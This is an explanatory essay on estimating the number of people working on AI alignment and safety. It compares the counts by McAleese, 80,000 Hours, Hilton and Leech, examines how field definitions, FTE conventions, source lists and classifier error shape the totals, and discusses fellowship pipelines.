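# How many people work on AI alignment, and whether headcount matters

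## What is counted, and why the number is cited

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems whatever the cause, including systems that pursue the wrong goal, criminals who misuse sound systems, and models that fail when their inputs stop resembling their training data. Neither field has a professional register, so people can only estimate how many work in it, and their estimates vary widely.

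In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated, in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*, that about 400 people worked directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something equally permanent). A 2025 tally of organisations came to 1,100 full-time equivalents. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) count 1,282 AI safety papers accepted by ten research conferences in 2025, or nearly 2,500 if papers on AI ethics are included.

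These three figures measure different things, so they could all be right. Anyone counting a research field must decide where the field ends, what unit to count, and where to get the names, and each decision can easily double or halve the answer.

### Where the field ends

Researchers do not agree on what belongs to AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), starts from a plain definition called the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many safety researchers would probably accept that definition. Yet people in the field often treat work on algorithmic bias, misinformation, privacy and the concentration of power as marginal or as part of another field, even though it clearly aims to reduce harm from AI.

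Harding and Kirk-Giannini find two narrower definitions in that practice. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety concerns catastrophic harm from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in built systems, estimates how likely each one is and proposes ways to reduce the risk. The engineering definition excludes theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power and proposals to license large models, because neither uses an engineer's methods. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, which bear on future catastrophes only if their lessons carry over to future systems. Under the catastrophic definition, two teams could therefore run much the same experiments, yet only the team that framed its paper around future systems would belong to the field. This is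 a serious problem for anyone trying to count researchers, because a sentence in a paper's introduction can decide whether its authors are included.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the wide definition because it explains what the field's very different projects have in common and connects problems that share a cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. They also expect the wide definition to reduce more harm, because projects would compete on merit and none would be excluded for its subject or method. One objection is that work on catastrophic risk would then get less attention. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would keep its place if it proved the better way to reduce harm.

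That is a reasonable argument about how to organise conferences and grants, but it is less useful for deciding whom to count. Someone who wants to know how many researchers are trying to stop a powerful system from pursuing the wrong goal learns little from a total that includes specialists in biased credit scoring. Even with the wide definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out much work on the legitimacy of power, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on using AI to help people flourish.

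There is also resentment between the safety and ethics camps, so a count that combines them will satisfy neither. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a "distraction argument" that attention to speculative extinction risks draws talent and money away from people whom AI systems harm now. It contrasts this with a complaint from the engineering side that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to build into a model.

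Silva and Oduro could measure how much the count depends on the definition of safety, because their collection covered some of the same conferences as Roytburg and Miller's. It included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety. On a first pass, Silva and Oduro classed 27.3% of these as safety, 31.0% as reliability and explanation, 32.1% as general machine learning and 9.6% as ethics. Roytburg and Miller had followed a broad agenda that includes robustness, uncertainty and every kind of explainability, while Silva and Oduro admitted only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Silva and Oduro criticize this narrower definition for excluding harm to Black communities, but they adopted it because AI companies' own safety frameworks use it. Most of the gap looks like a difference in definition, though some comes from a few technical terms that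 sound like safety but mean something else.

Even within the narrow class, alignment papers are a minority unless interpretability is included. Silva and Oduro sorted their 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 by main topic. They found 398 on alignment training, 113 on scalable oversight (supervising systems whose abilities exceed the supervisor's), and 37 on agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed agents). Together these make up 548 papers, a quarter of the class. Reasonable people disagree about whether interpretability, the study of how models work inside, is alignment research. Including its 761 papers more than doubles the total, to 1,309, or 60% of the class.

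The wider definitions don't always contain the narrower ones. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a definition that it calls broad by design, covering bias, explainability and robustness as well as alignment. But ETO ordinarily excludes research agendas and rates public-policy research as less likely to qualify, while Silva and Oduro's narrow class includes policy and governance. A scholar of AI treaties might well appear in their count and not in ETO's, and the reverse would be true of a specialist in biased training data.

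### People, full-time equivalents and authors

Headcount is the number of distinct people who do the work, whatever share of their time it takes. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers make one FTE. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the shared standard for national statistical offices, defines FTE as the hours a person actually spends on research in a given period, usually a year, divided by the hours people conventionally work in that period. An employee who works 40% of full-time hours, spends 60% of that time on research and is active for only six months of the year counts as 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 FTE.

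In a hypothetical university group of ten, two members work only on alignment, four spend a quarter of their time on it, and four do none. The headcount is 2 + 4 = 6, and the full-time equivalent (FTE) total is 2 + (4 × 0.25) = 3. A count limited to people whose main job is alignment gives two. If all ten sign a safety paper, a count of authors gives ten.

The count also depends on where the field's boundary is drawn. Suppose the four members who do no alignment work study bias in hiring software full time. Under the Safety Conception they are AI safety researchers, so the group's safety headcount is at least ten and its FTE at least seven, even though nobody's work has changed.

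The OECD asks statisticians to report both headcount and FTE, because counting only people whose main job is research underestimates the effort, and counting everyone who spends any time on it overestimates it. To partly correct for this, it recommends excluding from both totals anyone who spends less than 0.1 FTE on research, about 20 working days a year. This cutoff affects headcount a good deal and FTE very little. If the four part-timers in the invented group spent a twentieth of their time on alignment instead of a quarter, the cutoff would reduce the headcount from six to two, but the FTE total only from 2.2 to 2.

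Adding up headcounts from different organisations can also count people twice. A researcher with posts at a university and a non-profit appears in both, so the total is a count of jobs. FTE mostly avoids this because, by convention, no one can exceed one FTE in a year. Headcount also depends on whether it covers a single date or a whole year. A training programme that takes three successive groups of 30 people, each for four months, has 30 participants on any given day but 90 over the year. The OECD prefers a count on a fixed date, partly because a whole-year total makes double counting more likely.

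Authors are easier to count than everyone who works on alignment, because papers list names, but authorship doesn't show how much time someone spends on the work. Roytburg and Miller gathered 6,442 papers on safety and ethics from 2020 to 2025 and found 20,690 authors on them. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from a safety list rather than an ethics list, then scored each author across all their papers. They classed 9,634 authors as "pure" safety, but only 1,233 of them had at least two papers in the collection.

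Part of that drop comes from how authors are categorized, not from people who wrote one safety paper and went back to something else. An author with several papers has more chances to use an ethics keyword, and a single use moves the author into the mixed category, which includes 18.3% of all authors but 51.0% of those with two or more papers. Still, most of the 20,690 authors appear exactly once, and the data don't show how much time they spent on that paper.

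### Lists and what they miss

A count of the people in a field starts from a list, meaning any source that identifies members, such as staff pages, paper bylines, grant recipients or the alumni of a training programme. Coverage error arises when the list omits people who belong or includes people who do not. If a directory names 50 researchers, of whom 5 have left the field, and omits 15 who are in it, the field has 45 + 15 = 60 members. The directory's total is 10 too low, which understates its errors, since it is wrong about 20 people.

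*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) shows how much such a list depends on judgment. It extends an existing collection of safety papers with papers from 35 labs and from some individually chosen authors. The labs include both Meta and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that has worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone. Adding another lab could raise the count even if no one new had started working on AI safety.

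Omissions are usually the bigger concern. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025), 80,000 Hours says the 1,100 figure may be an undercount, because the underlying list covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks, though that covers more than alignment. Statistical offices face the same problem with companies, since few firms do research and no register names them all. The OECD advises surveying every firm known or very likely to do research, then a sample of all other firms to find any that were missed. A count of alignment researchers that covers only organisations known for alignment leaves out the second step.

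When a classifier, a program that sorts papers by topic, does the counting, the same two errors are measured by precision and recall. Suppose a collection contains 100 papers that truly concern safety, and the classifier labels 90 papers as safety, 72 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its safety labels that are right, is 72/90, or 80%. Its recall, the share of the true safety papers that it finds, is 72/100, or 72%. The 18 false inclusions partly cancel the 28 omissions, so the total of 90 is close to the true count. Multiplying the total by precision and dividing by recall gives the true count (90 × 0.80 / 0.72 = 100), so correcting it requires both rates.

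Improving either precision or recall usually worsens the other. Silva and Oduro set their first screen for recall, telling the model to keep doubtful cases. It kept 3,172 papers as safety papers, and a second, more careful reading confirmed 2,182 of them. ETO built its classifier from many small rules, such as keyword matches, and accepted a rule only if at least 74% of the papers it picked out were correct. That threshold applies to each rule, not to the finished classifier, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of ETO's safety papers are wrong. ETO asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

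Calculating either rate also requires knowing which papers "truly" concern safety, which depends on where one draws the boundary. The 27.3% overlap described above is, in effect, the precision of Roytburg and Miller's safety label under Silva and Oduro's definition. The same labels might be nearly perfect under Roytburg and Miller's own definition, and a better classifier cannot settle which definition to use.

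### Who cites the total

Career advisers cite the number most visibly. 80,000 Hours uses it to argue that AI risk is neglected, meaning that few people work on it and an extra person would therefore achieve more. It compares its count of a few thousand people with the staff of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation with around 3,000–4,000 employees. Environmental work surely does employ far more people than AI risk does, but this comparison doesn't measure how many more, because it sets a charity's entire staff against people whom 80,000 Hours selected for the problem they work on.

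People also tend to drop a total's definition when they repeat it. The same article gives 80,000 Hours' own 2022 estimate as about 300 people working on catastrophic risks from AI. The original estimate was 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, and about three quarters of the 400, or 300 people, were technical researchers. The article probably reports that technical share as the total. The original also gave a very uncertain estimate of another 800 or so people in complementary roles, and including them would bring the total for the same year to about 1,200.

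Journalists cite the figure to give a sense of scale, and they usually have room for only one number, without a footnote. Funders deciding how much money the field could absorb need to know how many people could take a grant. To them, a professor who spends a tenth of her time on alignment counts for more than 0.1 FTE, because she might work on it full time if someone paid for her replacement.

Governments routinely collect research statistics of this sort; the OECD mentions policymakers concerned with whether a country's research effort can sustain itself. In AI safety, governments also need to know whom to consult, and a total is little help without names. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want specialists in bias and surveillance to join specialists in catastrophic risk in political discussions of AI safety. An official who invited people only from a list of self-described AI safety organisations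 would probably leave out most of the specialists in bias and surveillance.

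## The 2025 count from a list of organisations

The figure of 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE) comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which he posted in September 2025 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites popular with people in the field. About 600 of the FTE are technical and about 500 are non-technical, meaning policy, governance and advocacy. The count is worth studying closely because McAleese published every entry, and people who work at some of the organisations corrected him in the comments.

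McAleese found the organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited their websites. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, shared further data. McAleese made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at each organisation's size from its team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and the names on them. For the large AI companies, he relied on research agendas and publications, and included only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. Where only some of a policy organisation's staff work on AI safety, he guessed the fraction.

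The guessing shows in the numbers. Of the 25 technical entries with ten or more FTE, 20 are multiples of five. These are the largest entries on each list:

| Organisation | List | Main activity | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Technical | Testing models for the government | 50 |
| Anthropic | Technical | Interpretability | 40 |
| METR | Technical | Testing models | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | Technical | Mixed | 30 |
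| Apart Research | Technical | Mixed | 30 |
| Goodfire | Technical | Interpretability | 29 |
| European AI Office | Non-technical | Governance | 50 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Non-technical | Governance | 40 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-technical | Governance | 25 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Non-technical | Research | 25 |

The technical entries add up to 629 FTE. Three of those organisations, with 25 FTE in total, closed in 2024, which leaves 604, or about 600. The last line of the technical table, however, gives 645. Apart Research was listed twice, with 10 and 40 FTE, until a reader pointed this out, and it is now listed once, with 30. The 645 presumably predates that correction, although the correction removed 20 FTE and the two totals differ by only 16. On the non-technical side, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTE, while the table lists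 45 organisations and 489 FTE. McAleese had told a commenter that he would add more AI companies to that list, so he may have updated the text but not the table. These discrepancies matter little, because the guess behind a single row could easily be off by as much.

How broadly AI safety is defined matters more. The post doesn't define it, but when a reader asked, McAleese answered that the technical organisations cover alignment, security, interpretability and evaluations, and deal with misuse as well as misalignment. By his categories, 122 of the 604 FTE work on interpretability, 100 on evaluations and 82 on the safety of language models. The largest category is miscellaneous, with 190. So the 604 covers technical AI safety in a fairly broad sense, and there is no way to work out a figure for alignment alone from the table.

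### Growth since 2022

In an earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese estimated 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, also in full-time equivalents, and rounded these to 300 and 100. He gave more attention to uncertainty in that count, setting a lower and an upper bound for each organisation that were meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time. He added up the bounds to get a range of 99 to 558 technical researchers.

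Adding the bounds this way assumes that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many would cancel, and the range would shrink to roughly 200 to 375. One person made all the guesses, so the errors probably lean the same way to some extent, and a fair range lies between the two. Neither range accounts for organisations he never found. The 2025 count has no ranges.

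An increase from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of 26% a year. Yet the exponential curve that McAleese fitted to his 2025 data rises by only 21% a year. Other reasonable comparisons give other rates again:

| What is compared | Earlier FTE | 2025 FTE | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two technical counts, rounded | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| The same counts, unrounded | 277 | 604 | 30% |
| The same counts, without the "Other" row of 2022 | 197 | 604 | 45% |
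| The 2025 list, projected back to 2022 | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| The curve fitted to 2010–2025 | | | 21% |

The "Other" row held 80 people who belonged to none of the listed organisations, such as independent researchers, trainees and students. McAleese found them by going through everyone who posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, over about six months. The 2025 list has no such row, only two named individuals. Leaving out the 80 makes the two counts more comparable and raises the estimated growth rate to 45% a year. That is probably too high, because part of the measured growth comes from a longer search in 2025.

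The 16% depends on an assumption that every organisation had always had its 2025 size, which McAleese made because he had no yearly staff numbers. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began, and 40 at Anthropic in 2021. For 2015 the method gives 56 FTE in total. A reader who was around at the time would have guessed at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Overcounting the early years makes growth look slower. Growth from 56 FTE in 2015 to 604 in 2025 is 27% a year, but from 30 it would be 35%.

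The same assumption distorts the most recent years. When an established organisation hires ten people, the method adds them to every year back to its founding, so only new organisations can make the yearly total rise. Those that began in 2025 add just 24 FTE. One commenter thought that the latest points looked like the top of an S-curve, where growth levels off. McAleese replied that it was only September and more organisations would appear before the year ended. That is true, but the curve would have flattened anyway because the method also counts the older organisations' 2025 hires in earlier years, so the flattening is not evidence that the field is slowing down.

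In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown linearly since its founding, which gave an estimated growth rate of 28% a year. This assumption is more realistic, though he notes that it fails for organisations that grow quickly and then stay the same size.

Another commenter estimated that the number of researchers working to make AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year, compared this with the 21% for safety, and concluded that safety was falling behind. He may be right, but the data are too uncertain to show it, since estimates of growth in safety range from 16% to 45%.

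Growth on the non-technical side is even harder to interpret. An increase from 100 to 500 is 71% a year. McAleese reports about 30%, but also says that a straight line fits the data well, and linear growth has no constant percentage rate. Much of the increase comes from a wider search. Twelve organisations on the 2025 list, with 123 FTE between them, already existed in 2022 according to McAleese's own founding dates, but are missing from the earlier count. The largest are the Future Society, the AI Objectives Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, and the last two work on a broad range of harms from AI. McAleese also cites a rise from 45 to over 300 in the number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance". Researchers choose these tags themselves, so some of the rise may come from people relabelling their existing work.

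### Who is missing, and who should not be there

The most important objection, which 80,000 Hours also makes, is that the list covers only self-described safety organisations. In the comments, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, said that the list misses a lot of safety work in universities. He said it also overcounts, because safety organisations employ people who do other things, but he expected the undercount to be larger.

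McAleese agreed that he was using safety organisations' staff as a proxy for the whole field. He gave the example of someone who divides her time between new alignment methods and ordinary benchmark tests, and thinks of herself as a language-model researcher. His count leaves her out, though a proper FTE total would include part of her time. In a March 2024 comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he had already said he suspected that safety research was growing faster in universities than in new organisations from effective altruism, the charitable movement that funded much of the early field.

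CHAI's entry shows how unreliable a single figure can be. McAleese lists it with 10 FTE, but the CHAI researcher put the true figure at about 18. In 2022 McAleese first wrote 30, then lowered it to 25 after comments. A fall from 25 to 10 would mean that CHAI lost 60% of its researchers in three years, which quite possibly didn't happen. Its team page is a poor guide because not everyone on it works on safety. The large companies are even harder to judge from outside, and one reader thought that DeepMind's safety team had at least 40 people, compared with the 30 listed.

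The CHAI researcher also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with AI safety in their names. The only group on the technical list that is clearly in China is Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTE. The non-technical list covers China better but includes at least one strange entry, the China AI Safety and Development Association, with 10 FTE. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who mapped the field for MATS, describes the association as a network of existing institutions with no staff of its own. The people in the network work for its member institutions, some of which may already be on the list.

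The non-technical list contains other overestimates. It gives the Leverhulme Centre 25 FTE, but a commenter who works there said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of very advanced AI. That would be about 6 FTE, close to the 4 that McAleese gave it in 2022. McAleese conceded that he might have guessed too high and offered to lower the figure. The commenter expected similar overestimates for other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

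However, some sizeable policy groups are missing. Two examples in the contractor's notes are Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group with 34 employees in spring 2026, and the Alliance for Secure AI Action, with nine. The first would have been among the largest entries on the non-technical list. Because some errors on that list raise the total and others lower it, the figure of about 500 could be too high or too low. Nearly all the corrections to the technical list would increase its total, so 600 is more likely an undercount.

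### Do the revisions reveal an undercount?

One reader estimated the size of the undercount from McAleese's revisions to past years. McAleese's 2022 model gave fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and his 2025 model gave more than 100. The reader suggested that McAleese kept revising past years upward because he was discovering people who had already worked in the field for years. If so, there must be more such people today whom he has yet to discover. The reader inferred that the present count should be 50–100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTE.

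McAleese replied that he had added organisations and also changed how he projects their sizes into the past. His published tables make it possible to separate the two effects. If every organisation grew in a straight line from zero at its founding to its latest size, as he assumed in 2022, the 2022 list gives about 25 FTE for 2016 and the 2025 list gives about 26. Almost all of the revision for that year therefore comes from the new projection method.

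The reader's idea is still a good one, and the 2025 technical list provides a better way to test it. Nineteen of its entries already existed in 2022, by McAleese's founding dates, but he did not list them then. They include the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20 FTE), David Bau's interpretability group (12) and Sharon Li's group at the University of Wisconsin (10). At their 2025 sizes they add up to 138 FTE, half of the 277 he counted in 2022. Most were probably smaller in 2022, and the "Other" row already covered some of their members, so these groups account for an undercount of less than 50%. Groups missing from both lists would raise it, as would university researchers who belong to no safety group. An undercount of 50% is therefore plausible, but the revisions are weak evidence for 100%.

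### Far more fellows than new jobs

If the count of 604 technical FTE grows at 21% a year, the field will add about 130 FTE in the following year. New researchers usually enter through fellowships, which are short programmes in which they carry out a project under a mentor. According to a forecast from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows would finish that year, or 16 to 20 for every FTE added.

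Organisations also hire to replace people who leave, which closes some of the gap. If a tenth of the 604 left each year (an invented rate), organisations would need to hire about 190 people to grow by 130. But that would still be fewer than one hire for every ten fellows, even if every hire were a former fellow.

Some fellows also appear more than once. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS. He found that 12.4% had done another fellowship before and 11.1% did another afterwards. The share who went on to another fellowship was 20.2% at ERA and 6.9% at MATS. If 12.4% of the 2026 fellows had also done one before, about 1,750 to 2,190 of them would be newcomers. The true number may be lower, because people are less likely to list the less competitive programmes on LinkedIn.

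The programmes are also short. MATS lasts ten weeks and now runs three times a year (MATS, 2026). A fellow who works full time for ten weeks contributes about 0.2 FTE over the year, so 2,000 to 2,500 such fellows would amount to 400 to 500 FTE. Part-time programmes would lower this rough estimate, while longer ones and funded extensions would raise it, but it is large compared with a technical total of 604. McAleese's list seems to include few of these people. It puts MATS at 20 FTE, and a commenter on the 2022 count recalled that MATS had 31 fellows in that summer's group alone. Whether to count trainees is a matter of definition, and the choice could change the total more than any of the corrections in the comments.

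Fellows' outcomes vary by programme. More than 40% of the first group in Anthropic's own fellowship joined the company full time, but this case is unusual because the company that trained them was also hiring. According to *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, about 70% of recent fellows at Pivotal continued on funded extensions of up to six months, so they were still doing research but did not yet have a permanent job. Many organisations hire very few new researchers because they have too few senior people to supervise them.

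Even so, MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. Clay found about the same share across the nine programmes he studied, which surprised several readers. He warns that he produced the figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment, without formally defining what counts as working in AI safety. His sample also consists of people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have left the field have less reason to do.

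Probably fewer than 80% of the 2026 newcomers will stay in the field. If 80% did, the field would gain 1,400 to 1,750 people in a single year, more than everyone McAleese counted. MATS measured the 80% rate on earlier, smaller groups from one of the most selective programmes, and the field adds only a few hundred jobs a year, too few for thousands of fellows. Some newcomers will stay in roles the list doesn't record, as doctoral students, independent researchers, or employees of companies and universities that don't advertise themselves as safety organisations.

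A second check doesn't depend on any forecast. If 80% of Clay's 647 fellows work in AI safety, that is about 520 people, or nearly half of the 1,093 FTE in McAleese's two tables. Those 520 include only former fellows of nine programmes whom Clay could find on LinkedIn, which leaves little room for everyone who entered the field by another route or before these programmes existed. Either the 80% is much too high or the count is too low. The count is probably too low, given everything the commenters found missing, though the 80% may well be too high too.

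### Counts since September 2025

The project the contractor worked on is the most likely successor to McAleese's count. Over several weeks in spring 2026, it recorded the headcount and annual spending of every AI safety organisation that could be found, almost entirely from public information. MATS expected to publish the results later that year.

*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes some of the difficulties of counting. Nick Fitz, who funds safety start-ups, appeared in a senior position at four organisations, so adding up staff pages would count him four times. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 groups and pays living stipends to some researchers, but many of its projects have nothing to do with AI. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, devotes an estimated 10–25% of its money and effort to AI risk and the rest to subjects such as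 climate and global health. The contractor expects such cases to become far more common as AI safety becomes an ordinary concern for organisations with wider aims. The count also left out the contractor, who worked on AI safety for weeks without being on any organisation's staff.

Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build safe AI, has raised $3 billion and has an estimated 50 employees. Counting all of them would put it level with the largest entry on McAleese's technical list. But the company has published little more than a 217-word manifesto, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 50 work on safety.

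The other recent figures are rougher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. A comment on the June 2026 post *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* estimates that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work". The term covers methods for supervising stronger models, the study of how training carries over to new situations, interpretability, and tests that try to provoke bad behaviour. This estimate is lower than 1,100 but compatible with it, because it leaves out all policy and advocacy work and much of the security and evaluation work in McAleese's technical list.

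## Two totals built from expert guesses

Before McAleese's 2025 list, the usual figure was 400, which 80,000 Hours put on its website in December 2022. Benjamin Hilton, who made the estimate, explained his method in *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI* (2023). He adjusted three existing sources to fit a single definition and averaged the results.

Hilton used a narrow definition, counting only FTE spent directly on existential risks from AI. He left out people still building skills for a future job, engineers who built systems mainly for other purposes even if safety researchers might use them, and people working on neighbouring problems, such as preventing war between great powers. He also excluded research on other harms from AI that happens to reduce the existential risk, which he called indirect work. This last rule was the hardest to apply.

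His first source was AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. The second was Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), which argues that universities do a lot of safety work that nobody counts. The third was McAleese's 2022 count, with a few organisations moved between categories. Hilton's estimates from each, with 90% intervals in brackets, were:

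| Source | Technical FTE | Governance FTE |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
| Geometric mean of the three | 312 | 107 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. For technical work, the cube root of 196 × 580 × 267 is about 312. For governance, the cube root of 151 × 100 × 81 is about 107. The total is 419, or around 400, of which three quarters are technical.

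A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the guesses, so it treats a guess that is double the true value and a guess that is half of it as equally wrong. That suits numbers that could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction. It also limits the influence of one very high guess. Ordinary averages would have given a total of 458, and the median of each column would have given 367, so the method of averaging matters much less than the numbers being averaged.

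Hilton spent about two days on the estimate. An earlier version took him three or four hours and came to 300, and he said the increase to 400 came from better estimation, not growth in the field. The "about 300" that 80,000 Hours still quotes for 2022 more likely comes from that earlier version than from the technical share. He saw little point in spending longer, because the problem would be highly neglected with either 300 or 400 people working on it, and more work would not fix the errors in the underlying data.

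His estimate for people in complementary roles was far weaker, with a range so wide that it is almost uninformative. He calculated the ratio of staff to researchers at organisations where AI Watch had enough data and applied it to the rest, which gave a mean of 770 FTE with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357.

### Three sources that are not independent

The three estimates roughly agree, but they aren't fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The first comes from AI Watch. Leech includes AI Watch's raw count of 778 people as one of several overlapping lists of the field, and warns that it contains many false positives. McAleese quotes 80,000 Hours' earlier figure of 300, which also came from AI Watch, and notes that his own total is roughly in line with previous estimates. His post also links to Leech's. Hilton adjusted all three estimates, so any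 mistake in his judgement of what counts as direct work would affect every row of the table.

Suppose that a field has 600 members and half of them work outside the well-known organisations. Three people who each count from staff pages might arrive at 280, 300 and 320. Their results agree closely, and all of them miss half the field. (Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between lists to estimate who is missing, but Hilton's method doesn't attempt this.)

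Hilton seems to have allowed for the problem in his interval for the total. He assumed that each estimate was roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. On that assumption, the pooled 90% interval would be about 260 to 700 if the errors were independent, and about 150 to 1,150 if they all went in the same direction. Hilton published 200 to 1,000, which is closer to the second range, so agreement among the sources narrows his interval only a little.

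The technical figure also averages estimates that count different people. Leech's estimate of 580 does add separate information, because it includes academics whom the other two mostly omit, and it is two to three times as high as either of them. Averaging treats this gap as random error, but much of it comes from the difference in who is counted. If academics belong in the total, the best of the three figures is probably Leech's, and if they don't, the best estimate is probably nearer the geometric mean of the other two, about 229. The published 312 isn't a good estimate under either definition.

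### Academics who work on safety for other reasons

Leech was responding to figures like 80,000 Hours' 2017 estimate that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. He thought such numbers left out research that people do for other reasons. A system that breaks when its input is slightly noisy is both a bad product and a safety hazard, so anyone who fixes it contributes to safety, whatever their motive. Research on making models transparent was already fashionable in academia in 2020, and by Leech's count it was a core part of 6 of the 11 alignment proposals that the researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

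To estimate the size of this contribution, Leech started with all the academic computer scientists who work on AI, between 84,000 and 103,000 people. He then multiplied by the share of their work that is relevant to controlling very advanced AI:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI work aimed at greater capabilities, and S is the share aimed at short-term safety, meaning the safety of present systems. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety. The first term covers capabilities research that turns out to help with long-term safety, and the second covers short-term safety research that does the same.

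Leech admits that none of these values is obvious. With made-up values of 90% for C, 5% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, SR is 0.0045 + 0.005 = 0.0095, or just under 1%. Out of 90,000 academics, that is the equivalent of 855 people. Leech then treats a unit of this work as 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at the problem, which reduces the total to 171.

For comparison, a well-known review of the field's work in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. Another of Leech's lists had 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and he knew that 37 of them were full-time. So less than 1% of academic AI research, even counted at a fifth of its size, could still outweigh the dedicated field of that time. This is why Leech was highly confident that the academic contribution was notable but not confident in his particular numbers.

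He also made several choices that lower the result. He left out academics in every field except computer science, as well as industry, whose published research was about a tenth the size of academia's. He counted university groups that work openly on long-term safety, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as part of the dedicated field. And he gave academia no credit for its senior researchers, who can train juniors, or for its influence on policy.

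The formula's main weakness is its reliance on SL, which appears in both terms, so the result is directly proportional to it. In the invented example, lowering SL from 10% to 1% cuts the final figure from 171 to 17. SL is also the value that safety researchers disagree about most, because it depends on whether work on today's systems will help with much more powerful ones. Someone who thinks it will help very little can accept every other number and still conclude that academia contributes almost nothing.

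Most of the replies were about the discount. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought alignment probably requires focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will seldom solve its core problems. He guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. With the invented numbers above and a dedicated field of 110, the academics' 30% would be worth about 47 dedicated researchers. Spread over 855 academics, that implies a discount of about 95% rather than 80%.

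Shlegeris also used Leech's evidence against him. To check the model, Leech had listed nine safety-relevant ideas from mainstream academia over roughly two decades, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour. He had then named two results from the dedicated field in 2019 alone that he considered more significant. Leech answered that the nine were just ones he had happened across, and that a proper search would find many more. That is fair, but it means the check is weak evidence for either side.

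Another commenter wasn't sure how much useful work is lost when a researcher doesn't have the right problem in mind. He thought the loss might be only 10%, but 98% wouldn't surprise him much either. In the invented example, those two discounts reduce 855 academics to 770 or 17. Counting the academics more carefully can't make up for that much uncertainty about the discount.

A commenter who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics argued that Leech had overlooked a lot of work done in companies. Hospitals and other customers need models that keep working when the images change, so the firms that sell to them have strong commercial reasons to solve that problem. But he also believed that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions does very little to show how models work. His experience supports both Leech's claim that a lot of adjacent work exists and the critics' claim that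 most of it doesn't transfer.

Even if Leech is right about the amount, it may not make AI safety less neglected than other problems. Nearly every problem benefits from research that people do for other reasons. One commenter pointed out that it would be odd to call animal welfare well-resourced because universities employ so many people who study animals. AI safety is less neglected by comparison only if it gets more of this accidental help than other problems do. Another commenter noted that a large total can also hide gaps. If safety requires solving both alignment and robustness, thousands of people working on robustness don't make up for a shortage of people working on alignment.

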